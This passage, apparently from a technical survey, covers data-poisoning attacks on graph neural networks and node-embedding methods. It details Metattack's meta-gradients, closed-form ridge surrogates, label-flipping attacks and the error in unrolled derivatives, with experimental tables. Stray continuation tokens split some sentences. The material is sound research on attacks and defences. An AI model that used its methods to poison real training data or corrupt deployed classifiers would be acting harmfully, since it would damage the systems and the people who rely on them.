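| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 36.1 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 16.3 | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| PolBlogs | Column Network | 7.6 | 11.2 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 59.0 | 52.3 |

On Cora-ML, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error by 7.9 percentage points, or about 200 extra mistakes, with 399 edge changes. DICE caused about 35 extra mistakes with the same budget. Nettack allows each target its degree plus two changes, so 399 changes would cover only about 50 nodes of average degree. Meta-Self caused about one new mistake for every two changes, so it must have affected many nodes at once, and Zügner and Günnemann traced most of the damage to the retrained weights.

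Even so, a GCN that classifies three-quarters of the nodes correctly is still useful. The results on Citeseer show the damage more clearly. After Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, both the GCN and the Column Network did worse there than a logistic regression that used only the node features, so the victim would have been better off without the graph.

The experiments also included a version of Nettack adapted to the global task, which picked a random unlabelled node for each change and attacked it. It was so slow that it finished within three days only on Citeseer, where it raised the GCN's error to 31.9%. Meta-Self raised the error to 34.6%. Meta-Train, whose loss covers only the labelled nodes, reached 30.3%, so accounting for retraining was not enough to beat a fixed surrogate with that loss.

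Neither loss is always better, so an attacker can't tell from these results which will suit a new graph. With 5% of the edges changed, Meta-Self did more damage in six of the nine rows. With 10%, Meta-Train raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 37.3%, compared with 34.5% for Meta-Self, and did more damage to all three victims on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, Meta-Self still did much more damage to the GCN, raising its error to 38.6%, compared with 31.8% for Meta-Train.

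Small budgets had much less effect. When the attacker changed 1% of Cora-ML's edges (about 80), the GCN's error was 17.0% with Meta-Self and 16.2% with Meta-Train, both close to the 16.6% error on the clean graph. PolBlogs was more vulnerable, and Meta-Self raised the GCN's error there from 6.4% to 11.4% with a 1% budget.

Knowing the true test labels helped surprisingly little. The version with true labels beat Meta-Self in only five of the nine rows, and against the GCN on Cora-ML it did 3.5 points less damage. Wrong guesses are therefore unlikely to be Meta-Self's main weakness. If the attacker could solve the bi-level problem exactly for the actual victim, using true labels instead of guesses could not make the attack worse. It sometimes did, which suggests that the greedy search, the gradient estimates and the mismatch between surrogate and victim matter at least as much as wrong guesses.

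An experiment with node features also suggests that Meta-Self chooses its changes imperfectly. On Citeseer, it could change either an edge or a feature at each step, with the total number of changes kept at 10% of the number of edges. An attacker who chose perfectly would never do worse with more options, but the GCN's error was 37.2%, slightly lower than the 38.6% from edge changes alone. However, the uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap.

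Meta-Self transferred unevenly to other victim models. It raised the Column Network's error on all three graphs, by 3.0 points on Cora-ML and 10.3 on PolBlogs. Although DeepWalk learns its node vectors without labels, its error on PolBlogs rose to 59.0%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between the two classes. On Citeseer, Meta-Self had no effect on DeepWalk, but DICE raised its error to 39.1% and the adapted Nettack to 41.2%.

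The attack also worked in a test where the attacker saw only the labelled nodes and enough of their neighbours to make up 30% of the graph. When the chosen changes were applied to the full graph, the victim models made more mistakes than on the clean graph.

Later work has confirmed the order of the attacks in these 2019 results more clearly than the size of their effects. Peng and Xu repeated the attacks on Cora-ML in 2026, again with 10% of the nodes labelled and 5% of the edges changed. The GCN's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 84.5% with DICE, 82.4% with Meta-Train and 80.6% with Meta-Self. The ranking was the same, but Meta-Self lowered accuracy by 5.0 points instead of 7.9. Peng and Xu used a standard GCN as the surrogate, which may account for some of the difference.

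Their own attack reduced accuracy to 73.8%, so the original Metattack is no longer the strongest of its kind. It is still commonly used to test models, including newer kinds. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) uses graphs poisoned by Metattack to retrain the component that converts graph data into input for a language model.

### Which edges the attack changes

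Zügner and Günnemann sorted Meta-Self's changes on Cora-ML by type.

| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five changes add an edge, usually between nodes of different classes. This fits how a GCN works, because it averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject, so edges between classes make these averages less distinct.

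That pattern alone does not explain the damage, because DICE always follows it and does far less harm. About 13% of Meta-Self's changes break the pattern by joining nodes of the same class or separating nodes of different classes. The comparison is imperfect because DICE may remove edges much more often than Meta-Self does, but it suggests that which nodes an edge connects matters more than whether their classes differ. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack* finds one preference for certain nodes, with changes spread unevenly between labelled and unlabelled ones.

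The added edges are also hard to recognise. Zügner and Günnemann compared them with the original edges by how far apart the two nodes had been, how many neighbours they had, and how many shortest paths ran through the edge. They found that the attack had only a slight tendency to join distant nodes with few neighbours, and they left open why these edges are so harmful.

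## When can a formula replace training?

Metattack runs a hundred training steps to choose each edge, then backpropagates through all of them. This is unnecessary if the surrogate's trained weights have an explicit formula, as the least-squares line does in Mei and Zhu's Lake Mendota example.

Training a linearised GCN with squared error becomes ridge regression, so a formula gives the weights that minimise the loss. The model's usual loss, cross-entropy, is also convex, but it has no such formula.

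### Ridge regression on smoothed features

Let Z be the rows of Â²X that belong to labelled nodes, and let Y hold their labels, with a 1 in the column for each node's class and 0 elsewhere. The surrogate's weights W minimise

Σ_i d_i ‖y_i − z_i W‖² + ξ‖W‖²,

where y_i and z_i are the rows of Y and Z for node i. The factor d_i lets a rare class count for more, and the ridge penalty ξ discourages large weights. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero. With the factors d_i on the diagonal of a matrix D, this condition is

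(ZᵀDZ + ξI) W = ZᵀDY,

so the trained weights are

W* = (ZᵀDZ + ξI)⁻¹ ZᵀDY.

For any ξ above zero, the inverse exists and the solution is unique, even if there are more features than labelled nodes. The solution doesn't depend on random starting weights, which removes one source of noise found in Metattack's gradients. The graph enters the formula only through Z, so the attacker can substitute W* into the loss L_atk. The loss then depends only on the adjacency matrix, which reduces the problem to one level.

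The matrix to invert has one row per feature, which means 1,433 rows on Cora. An equivalent formula has one row per labelled node instead:

W* = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + ξD⁻¹)⁻¹Y.

The two agree because (ZᵀDZ + ξI)Zᵀ and ZᵀD(ZZᵀ + ξD⁻¹) both multiply out to ZᵀDZZᵀ + ξZᵀ. With 140 labels on Cora, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments, the attacker inverts a 140 × 140 matrix.

### How the trained weights respond to an edge

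To rank edges by gradient, the attacker needs the derivative of W*. Take D = I, so that (ZᵀZ + ξI)W* = ZᵀY, and suppose that a small change in the graph changes Z by dZ. Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

dW* = (ZᵀZ + ξI)⁻¹ [dZᵀ(Y − ZW*) − ZᵀdZ W*].

The first term in the brackets contains the residuals Y − ZW*, so a labelled node that the surrogate fits badly has more influence through it. In the second term, dZ W* is the change in the labelled nodes' scores at the old weights, and refitting partly cancels this change. The scores of all the nodes change by d(Â²X)W* + Â²X dW*, where the first part is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect.

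For a linear model with squared loss, the formula gives the same derivative as unrolled gradient descent on the same loss, provided that training converges. In Metattack's recursion, the derivative stops changing once it equals −H⁻¹M. For ridge regression, up to a common factor, H is ZᵀZ + ξI and −M is the expression in square brackets, so −H⁻¹M is the derivative that the formula gives.

Those conditions can affect whether an edge looks useful. This example uses the same six documents as before, with the same single weight w and the same two labelled nodes, a and q. The target values are −1 for a and +1 for q, and ξ = 1. On the clean graph, w is 2/3, so the target document t has a score of −0.667. Removing the edge between q and r raises w to 0.674, which pushes t slightly further into its original class. With the two-step cross-entropy surrogate, the same removal lowered w and moved t towards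 the wrong class.

Changing only the penalty can also reverse the effect of removing the edge. With ξ = 4, the removal lowers w from 0.333 to 0.329. Removing the edge shrinks q's smoothed feature, so under a weak penalty w must grow for the surrogate to keep fitting q's label closely. Under a strong penalty, the residual is large and the first term in the brackets dominates, so w falls.

Here too, derivatives only estimate the effect of changing an edge. For ξ = 1, the estimated rise in w is 0.006, but removing the edge raises it by 0.008. An attacker with enough time can avoid this error by recomputing W* for each candidate edge instead of differentiating.

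### A classifier that is its own formula

Gaur and Sharma (2026), in *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning*, use ridge regression as the classifier itself, not just as a stand-in for one. They do this for unlearning, which means removing a deleted record's influence from a trained model. Solving the formula again after deleting an edge gives the same weights as retraining from scratch, which they confirmed in 109 configurations.

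They also avoid solving the whole system again. With two rounds of averaging, changing an edge alters the smoothed features of only the nodes within two steps of it, so a local update is enough. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,000 papers, local updates were 21 to 45 times faster than solving the full system. An attacker could use the same update to score real edge flips exactly.

Such a victim can still be accurate. The closed-form classifiers matched or beat the best ordinary two-layer graph network on all nine datasets where Gaur and Sharma compared them. On ogbn-arxiv, a more elaborate closed-form method reached 71.91% accuracy, 0.17 points above the plain GCN on the benchmark's leaderboard. These results are not due to ridge regression alone, because some of the classifiers smooth their predictions afterwards or stack several ridge fits. Gaur and Sharma also use validation nodes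 to choose the penalty and the number of averaging rounds. If the owner of a poisoned graph repeats that choice, the settings may change, and the formula with the old settings will then no longer predict the result.

### From ridge regression to an attack

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, used regression formulas to attack graph anomaly detection, the task of finding suspicious nodes such as fraudulent accounts. One of the detectors they attacked, OddBall, is itself trained by formula. For every node, OddBall counts the nodes and edges in the network formed by that node and its neighbours. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of these counts by least squares and flags nodes far from the line. The neighbours of a flagged node are either almost all linked to each other or hardly linked at all.

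The least-squares formula is an exact replacement for OddBall's training. However, the attack drops the logarithm and normalisation from the anomaly score while it searches for edges to change. The best attacks cut the scores of ten targets, chosen from the 50 most anomalous nodes, by up to about 90% while changing fewer than 2% of the edges. On a Bitcoin trading network, 94.7% of the changed edges involved a target.

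For detectors based on GCNs, the formula applies only to a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues train a linearised GCN by weighted ridge regression, with D giving more weight to the rare anomalous nodes. They train on 90% of the nodes, so the inverse with one row per feature is the smaller of the two on Cora. An unweighted version of the attack did noticeably less damage on that dataset.

Zhu and colleagues' search method, BinarizedAttack, gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1. In the forward pass, it flips each pair whose number is at least 0.5 and computes the attack loss on the resulting 0/1 graph, using weights from the formula. In the backward pass, it uses the gradient to update the underlying numbers, keeping them between 0 and 1. The technique comes from neural networks with binary weights. A penalty on the numbers replaces the strict budget, so the search can revise earlier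 choices for as many steps as needed. The researchers repeat the search with several penalty strengths and keep the most damaging graph for each budget.

They compared this with two simpler searches. GradMaxSearch is greedy and flips the pair with the most promising gradient at each step. ContinuousA treats all entries of the adjacency matrix as real numbers, optimises them to convergence and then flips the pairs whose entries changed most.

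The experiments used Cora, Citeseer and the blog network BlogCatalog, to which Zhu and colleagues added anomalies by linking every pair of nodes within random groups. They measured damage by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous node above a random normal one. BinarizedAttack lowered the surrogate's AUC more than either alternative on all three networks. Its advantage over the greedy search reached about 0.15 on Citeseer and 0.08 on Cora. At the largest budget, around 30% of the edges, AUC on Citeseer fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

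Budgets that large can make an attack detectable. At 25%, a statistical test detected the change in Citeseer's degree distribution, though not in those of the other two networks. Smaller attacks did much less damage when Zhu and colleagues tested the poisoned graphs on six GCN-based detectors. On Cora, a reweighted GCN's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 with 2–5% of the edges changed, and to 0.54 with 20–25% changed. The AUC of GraphSMOTE, which generates extra examples of the rare class, stayed at 0.73 under the smaller attacks and fell to 0.63 under the larger ones.

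All three searches use the ridge formula, so their comparison tests how to search over discrete graphs, not whether a formula works better than a meta-gradient. Metattack differentiates through GCN training by unrolling it, yet Zhu and colleagues, who cite Metattack, justify the formula by calling such training non-differentiable. The 0/1 edges have no derivative, and the formula doesn't change that. If the search found the global optimum, solving the one-level problem would give the best attack on the surrogate, not on a GCN-based detector as Zhu and colleagues claim.

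To check the surrogate, they compared its AUC when trained by formula with its AUC after 1,000 steps of gradient descent. The table gives the averages over five splits and the largest difference in any one split.

| Network | Formula | Gradient descent | Largest difference in one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.074 |
| Citeseer | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.139 |
| BlogCatalog | 0.856 | 0.842 | 0.030 |

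The averages agree well, but the results on individual splits do not, and an attacker works with one split. Similar AUC on a clean graph is also weak evidence that the two kinds of training respond similarly to a changed edge, as the six-document example illustrates.

The two losses also don't match. The formula fits scores to 0 and 1, but the attack loss is cross-entropy and passes those scores through a sigmoid. A normal node with a perfect score of 0 then has an anomaly probability of 0.5, and an anomaly with a perfect score of 1 has only 0.73. The attack therefore starts from badly calibrated probabilities. This doesn't affect AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

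In practice, setting ξ too low or too high weakened the attack, and its performance was unstable for ξ between 0.001 and 0.01. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.1.

### DeepWalk without the walks

DeepWalk poses a different obstacle because its random-walk sampling step has no derivative. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) attacked DeepWalk and LINE using their KKT conditions. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) avoided both the random walks and the training.

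They relied on an earlier result that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk factorises a matrix that can be computed directly from A. Each entry reflects how often two nodes occur close together on random walks. Singular value decomposition gives the best factorisation with k dimensions, and its loss is

√(σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + …),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the matrix's singular values in decreasing order. The attacker can therefore calculate how well the best possible vectors would fit a poisoned graph without learning any vectors.

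Calculating this for every possible flip would still take too long, so Bojchevski and Günnemann made further approximations. They estimate how a flip changes the graph's generalised eigenvalues, which take node degrees into account. For an eigenvalue λ with eigenvector u, adding an edge between i and j changes λ by approximately

2u_i u_j − λ(u_i² + u_j²),

and removing one changes it by the negative of this amount. The new eigenvalues give upper bounds on the singular values. DeepWalk's matrix also contains a logarithm of each entry, which the attack omits because there is no known way to follow its effect on the singular values. For edge additions, the attack scores only a random sample of pairs.

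Even so, over 20,000 flips on Cora, the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss, including the logarithm. A gradient-based version reached only 0.11, another sign that gradients can predict the effect of a whole flip poorly.

They then retrained DeepWalk on the poisoned graphs. Removing 500 edges from Cora, or 6.3% of the total, lowered a classifier's F1 score by 5.2 points when they computed its input vectors by factorisation and by 4.7 points when they trained the vectors in the usual way. The similar losses support treating DeepWalk as a factorisation. Removing 500 edges chosen by a centrality measure lowered the score by only 0.7 and 1.2 points, respectively. On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges lowered classification performance by more than 23%.

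For attacks on a single node, the formula covers only part of the training. The attack estimates the node's new vector, but it scores the edges using a fixed classifier trained on the clean vectors. Even so, with a budget of the target's degree plus three, it succeeded against 77.9% of Cora's nodes, compared with 33.6% for random changes. Bojchevski and Günnemann proposed treating the classifier's training as a third level in future work.

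### Label propagation

The formulas become simpler when an attacker changes labels instead of edges. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) attacks label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges of a graph. The paper builds the graph from the data by linking every pair of examples, with weaker links between examples whose features are further apart.

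Label propagation keeps the known labels fixed and makes each other node's value the weighted average of its neighbours' values. These conditions form a linear system with the solution

ŷ_u = K y_l,

where y_l contains the known labels, ŷ_u contains the predictions, and K depends only on the graph. This is the victim's own procedure, so the formula is exact. If an attacker changes the labels by δ, the predictions change by exactly Kδ.

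Liu and colleagues also solve the attacker's problem exactly for regression, where labels are real numbers. If the attacker wants to move the predictions as far as possible from their original values, the best δ of a given size points along the leading right singular vector of K, the direction that K stretches most. If the attacker knows the true values and wants to maximise the error, the problem is no longer convex, but Liu and colleagues prove that a suitably initialised gradient method finds the global optimum except in a rare special case. On cadata, a dataset of 8,000 examples, a label change with norm 3 raised the prediction error from 0.2 to 0.3, although the labels had a norm of about 37.

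Classification is harder because the attacker can only flip each label. The formula still removes the inner training problem, but choosing the best set of flips is NP-hard. Liu and colleagues compared a greedy search with a gradient-based search that learns a flipping probability for each label. To make gradients usable, the second method replaces the discrete choice between classes with a smooth function. It found better attacks than the greedy search on rcv1, a text dataset, when the attacker could flip many labels.

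In classifying handwritten 1s and 7s, accuracy fell from 98.46% to 50% after three label flips according to the results section, or two according to the abstract. Classification of the text data was much more robust, and it took about 30 flips among 1,000 labels to reach the same error. The attack worked almost as well with predicted labels for the unlabelled examples as with the true ones.

Liu, Huang and Yi later used the same kind of model to attack graph neural networks in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*. Label propagation is only a surrogate in this attack, so an exact solution for it is not necessarily exact for the victim network.

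### Flipping labels with linear and kernel surrogates

A flipped label changes a GCN's predictions only through training, because the model does not take labels as input when it classifies a node. An attacker using a fixed surrogate would find that no flip has any effect. Label flipping therefore tests only how well an attacker predicts the effect of retraining.

The indirect effect can be large. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) retrained a GCN for every possible single label flip on a 93-node piece of Cora-ML. The worst flip lowered its average accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%.

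For larger graphs, they use ridge regression on a linearised GCN. An attack called LafAK had done this in 2020 for two classes, and Lingam and colleagues extend it to any number. If Z_u contains the smoothed features of the unlabelled nodes and H the altered labels, the surrogate's predictions are QH, where

Q = Z_u(ZᵀZ + ξI)⁻¹Zᵀ.

The graph does not change, so the attacker computes Q once. The attack minimises the sum of the test nodes' scores for their true classes, which is linear in H. Changing the label of node l from class a to class b alters that sum by

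(sum of Q_il over test nodes i in class b) − (sum of Q_il over test nodes i in class a).

Each label flip changes the score sum by an amount that does not depend on the other flips, whereas the effect of changing an edge depends on which edges have already changed. The attacker can therefore find the false class that lowers the sum most for each labelled node, then flip the labels that give the largest reductions until the budget runs out. This finds the optimum, so no greedy approximation is needed. Lingam and colleagues prove that an ordinary linear-programming solver also finds it. However, the score sum is a substitute for accuracy, and it can fall without turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

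A neural tangent kernel, which describes how an infinitely wide network responds to training, can also replace the linearised GCN. Training the infinitely wide GCN with squared error amounts to kernel regression, which has a similar formula. For a GCN of ordinary width, the formula is again an approximation. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses such kernels to write label flipping as a mixed-integer program. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* lists linearised models, kernels and gradient methods as the typical approaches to label poisoning.

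Lingam and colleagues can solve the surrogate's problem exactly, so they can also measure how much its squared loss matters. They trained models on the same poisoned Cora-ML labels with cross-entropy and with squared loss. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the cross-entropy model was.

| Labels changed | Flips between two classes only | Flips to any class |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.02 | 1.79 |
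| 10% | 1.55 | 3.76 |
| 15% | 0.69 | 6.01 |
| 20% | −0.82 | 8.36 |
| 30% | −2.18 | 9.88 |

When the attacker could change labels to any class, the chosen flips overfitted the squared-error surrogate, and the gap between their effect on the surrogate and on the real victim grew with the budget. The gap stayed small when flips were restricted to two classes. The restricted attacks were also stronger on average against GCNs with tuned settings, even though the unrestricted attacks could have used the same flips. Getting closer to the surrogate's optimum can therefore weaken an attack on the real victim.

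Tuning matters because a real victim may choose new settings after the attack, which a formula with a fixed ξ cannot predict. Earlier studies evaluated label attacks with default settings. When Lingam and colleagues tuned a GCN on Cora-ML with just 20 configurations, changing 5% or 15% of the labels with the attack by Liu, Huang and Yi worked no better than flipping the same number at random. Earlier evaluations also assumed clean validation labels, often many more of them than training labels, and class-balanced training sets. Correcting these and other flaws reduced LafAK's effect on Cora-ML by about nine points on average.

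Under the corrected evaluation, the ridge attack with two-class flips was the strongest overall, and it did almost as well with predicted test labels as with true ones. On ogbn-arxiv, it lowered accuracy to 48.2% by changing 5% of the training labels, compared with 55.6% for Liu, Si and colleagues' label-propagation attack and 66.9% for random flips. With 3% of the labels changed, however, the label-propagation attack lowered accuracy to 60.6%, compared with 62.2% for the ridge attack.

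The ridge attacks also beat meta-gradient attacks on average, even though the meta-gradient attacks unrolled the training of an actual GCN. Lingam and colleagues suggest that finding the surrogate's exact optimum helped, while the meta-gradient attacks were hard to optimise. But the researchers unrolled only 15 training steps, while the victim models could train for up to 1,000, and they did not tune the meta-gradient attacks further because of the computation required. A longer or better-tuned simulation might have narrowed the gap.

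## How much of the damage comes through retraining, and which approximations capture it?

Simulating the victim's training is worthwhile only if much of the damage comes through the retrained weights. Retraining seems to account for little of the damage in a direct attack on one node, since Nettack succeeds with frozen weights. It accounts for most of the damage from Metattack, and methods that need less computation differ in how much of that damage they recover.

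### The two parts of the damage

Let L(A, θ) be the attacker's loss for a graph A and weights θ, and let θ*(A) be the weights that training produces on that graph. The graph appears twice in L(A, θ*(A)), so the chain rule gives two terms:

dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ)(dθ*/dA).

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the indirect effect. Metattack's meta-gradient has the same two terms, with θ_T in place of θ*.

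*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two terms separately for individual edges in Cora, both for the validation loss and for two measures of how well information travels through the network. The terms were similar in size but only weakly correlated, so an attacker can't use an edge's direct effect as a guide to its total effect.

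However, an attack picks unusual edges, and for these the balance can be very different. Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. They then tested each set of weights on both graphs. The table shows the accuracy.

| Graph used for prediction | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
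|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Poisoned | 0.83 | below 0.50 |

Almost all of the damage is in the weights. With weights trained on the clean graph, heavily altering the graph lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, whereas with poisoned weights accuracy is only 0.52 even on the clean graph.

That budget is five times the usual 5%. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar comparison at 5%. On Cora, graphs poisoned by Meta-Self raised a GCN's error from 18.2% to 22.7% with its original weights and to 29.6% with retrained weights. The direct effect thus accounts for 4.5 of the 11.4 extra points on Cora, and for 2.3 of 10.8 on Citeseer. These figures probably overstate the role of retraining, because Xu and colleagues warn that their retrained weights may be suboptimal, which would itself raise the error.

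### An exact formula for the change in the weights

The difficult part of the total derivative is dθ*/dA. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero there:

∇_θL_train(θ*(A), A) = 0.

This has to remain true when the graph changes slightly. Differentiating both sides with respect to A gives

H (dθ*/dA) + ∇_A∇_θL_train = 0,

where H is again the Hessian of the training loss. Solving for the unknown derivative gives the implicit formula:

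dθ*/dA = −H⁻¹ ∇_A∇_θL_train.

The formula uses only the final weights, not the training path. Mei and Zhu's optimality conditions lead to the same result for data without a graph. For ridge regression, the formula reduces to the expression for dW* in the previous section.

The formula has three conditions, and a GCN can violate all of them. First, the training loss must have continuous second derivatives near the solution, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. Second, the gradient must be zero, so the formula does not strictly apply to a model whose training stopped early. Third, H must be invertible, which it is not even for a linearised GCN on Cora-ML if there is no penalty on the weights. Cora-ML has 2,879 features and only about 281 labelled nodes, so many changes to W leave every labelled node's score the same, and the training loss is flat in those directions. Adding a ridge penalty makes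 H invertible here.

The formula describes only how the current minimum moves when the graph changes slightly. It doesn't predict which minimum a retrained victim model will reach, because a GCN with a ReLU can reach different minima from different random starts.

A common fix is damping, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to H to make it invertible. But damping has the same effect as an extra weight penalty, so the resulting estimate is for a slightly different training problem. Heo and colleagues instead estimate how the weights would move if someone fine-tuned the model on the changed graph while keeping its weights and outputs close to the originals. With the usual loss functions, the matrix in their estimate is always invertible.

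They tested the estimates on a four-layer GCN by carrying out this fine-tuning. Predicted and actual effects had correlations of up to 0.95. An earlier method called GIF, which includes only the indirect term and assumes a convex loss, had correlations of 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the three measures. The comparison isn't quite fair because GIF was scored against a full retraining from the original starting weights, while the new method was scored against a fine-tuning that stays close to the trained model. A poisoned victim normally trains from scratch, so the correlation of 0.95 is weak evidence of how well the method predicts the effect of a poisoning attack.

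The estimates also become less accurate as changes accumulate. When Heo and colleagues inserted 100 edges at once, the predicted and actual values still had a correlation of 0.84, but the predictions were further off. They attribute this to larger changes in the weights, which a derivative taken at the starting point can't capture.

### How unrolling approaches the formula

Unrolling reaches the same derivative as long as training converges. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) prove this in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* for any training step that is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two sets of weights by at most a fixed factor ρ < 1. Gradient descent has this property if the loss is strongly convex (curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction), its gradient does not change too abruptly, and the step size is suitable. Gradient descent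 with momentum, which Metattack uses, does not generally have this property, although weaker results still hold close to the solution.

Suppose that e₀ is the distance between the initial weights and the trained ones, and ė₀ is the initial error in the derivative. After k steps, the error in the derivative is at most

ρᵏ ė₀ + kρᵏ⁻¹ Γ e₀,

where Γ is large if the derivatives of the training step vary quickly with the weights. The first term shrinks from the start. The second contains the factor kρᵏ⁻¹, which grows before it shrinks and peaks after roughly 1/(1 − ρ) steps. If ρ is 0.99, the peak comes at about 100 steps, the length of Metattack's inner runs.

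The weights can therefore improve at every step while their derivative becomes less accurate. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) named this effect and analysed it for quadratic losses. A large learning rate eventually gives fast convergence, but the derivative may first be unreliable for a long period. A smaller rate weakens the effect but slows convergence. The bound is only an upper limit, so the error won't necessarily grow in a particular case.

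### A worked example: one edge and one weight

A graph with three nodes is enough to show the effect. The first node has a known label of 1 and a feature of 1. The second has no label and a feature of −1. The third, the test node, has no neighbours, a feature of 1 and a true label of 1. The attacker can link the first two nodes and wants to lower the test node's score.

The surrogate averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours and multiplies the result by a single weight w. If the possible edge has weight a, the labelled node's averaged feature is

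z = (1 − a)/(1 + a).

It is 1 without the edge and 0 with it. Training minimises ½(1 − zw)² + ½ξw² with ξ = 0.1, and the ridge formula gives

w* = z/(z² + 0.1).

The test node's score is just w, so without the edge it is 0.909.

With fixed weights, the derivative of this score with respect to a is zero because the edge doesn't touch the test node, so any effect must come through training. In the implicit formula, H is 1.1 and the mixed derivative is −1.64, so the derivative of w* is 1.64/1.1 = 1.49.

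The next table shows what an attacker would get by unrolling gradient descent instead, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5.

| Training steps | Weight w | Derivative of w with respect to a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.725 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.826 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.892 | +1.09 |
| 10 | 0.909 | +1.47 |
| Fully trained | 0.909 | +1.49 |

After one or two steps, the derivative has the wrong sign. After three steps, the weight is within 10% of its final value, but the derivative is only a sixth of its final value.

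The sign changes because the edge pushes w down early in training and up later. Each step multiplies the previous derivative by 0.45 and adds 2w − 1, where w is the weight before that step. At first w is small and the model underfits the labelled node, so shrinking z makes the update towards the label smaller and lowers w. Once w exceeds 0.5, the added term becomes positive because fitting the label with a smaller z requires a larger weight.

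This is a small example of the curse of unrolling. Before training starts, the derivative is 0 and its error is 1.49. The error rises to 2.49 after one step and is still 1.94 after two, so an attacker who unrolls only one or two steps gets a worse estimate than one who ignores retraining. With a step size of 0.1, the largest error falls to 1.97, but the derivative has the wrong sign until the 14th step.

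Even the exact derivative is a poor guide to the effect of adding the whole edge. Extrapolating linearly from it, w* would rise from 0.909 to about 2.40. Instead, w* rises to 1.58 when a is about 0.52, then falls to 0 when a reaches 1, because the full edge makes the labelled node's averaged feature zero and the model learns nothing from it.

An attacker who relied on the exact derivative would reject this edge, even though it wipes out the test node's score. An attacker who stopped after one training step would choose it, but only because two errors happened to cancel. Longer training brings the computed derivative closer to the exact one, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a derivative, which describes an infinitesimal change, to predict the effect of changing a whole edge.

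The curse has two simple remedies. One is truncation, which means differentiating only the later training steps. In the bound from Mehmood and colleagues, skipping the first T′ steps multiplies the harmful second term by a further ρ^T′. The other is a warm start, in which each new run begins with the weights from the previous one. In the example, starting from the trained weight of 0.909 gives derivatives of +0.82, +1.19 and +1.35 after one, two and three steps, so the sign is right from the first step.

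Metattack uses neither remedy, although warm starts would suit the problem, since changing one edge usually moves the solution only slightly.

A short run from a warm start still recovers only part of the weights' response to a change in the graph. Near the solution, k steps of size α recover a fraction 1 − (1 − αh)ᵏ of the response in a direction where the loss has curvature h. With α = 0.1, 20 steps recover 88% of the response when h = 1 but only 2% when h = 0.01. Short runs therefore miss most of the response in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and a change to the graph can move the weights a long way in those directions.

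### Retraining is not the same as predicting retraining

An attacker has to decide whether to retrain the surrogate after each change to the graph and, separately, whether to account for how the next edge would change the surrogate's weights.

| Attack | Retrains after each change | Accounts for the next change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | No | No |
| First-order attack | Yes | No |
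| Metattack | Yes | Yes |

Heo and colleagues use the fourth combination. They train a model once, estimate the full effect of editing each edge, including the resulting change in the weights, and then edit the highest-ranked edges together.

The first-order attack retrains the surrogate and then computes the gradient with the new weights held constant. In the three-node example, it would give the edge a score of zero no matter how often it retrained, because each gradient includes only the direct effect.

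Zügner and Günnemann compared this approach with Metattack. They also tried a heuristic called A-Meta, which adds up gradients from every stage of training:

Σ_t ∇_A [λL_train(θ_t, A) + (1 − λ)L_self(θ_t, A)].

The attacker again treats the weights θ_t as constants, so it needs no second derivatives and can discard each set of weights after use. A-Meta-Train sets λ to 1, A-Meta-Self sets it to 0, and A-Meta-Both sets it to 0.5. The approximation comes from earlier work on meta-learning, and Zügner and Günnemann acknowledge that it has no direct connection to the formula for the meta-gradient. Their intuition is that the sum points in the direction that raised the loss most, on average, during training.

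The table shows the error of a retrained GCN, in per cent, after each attack had changed 5% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

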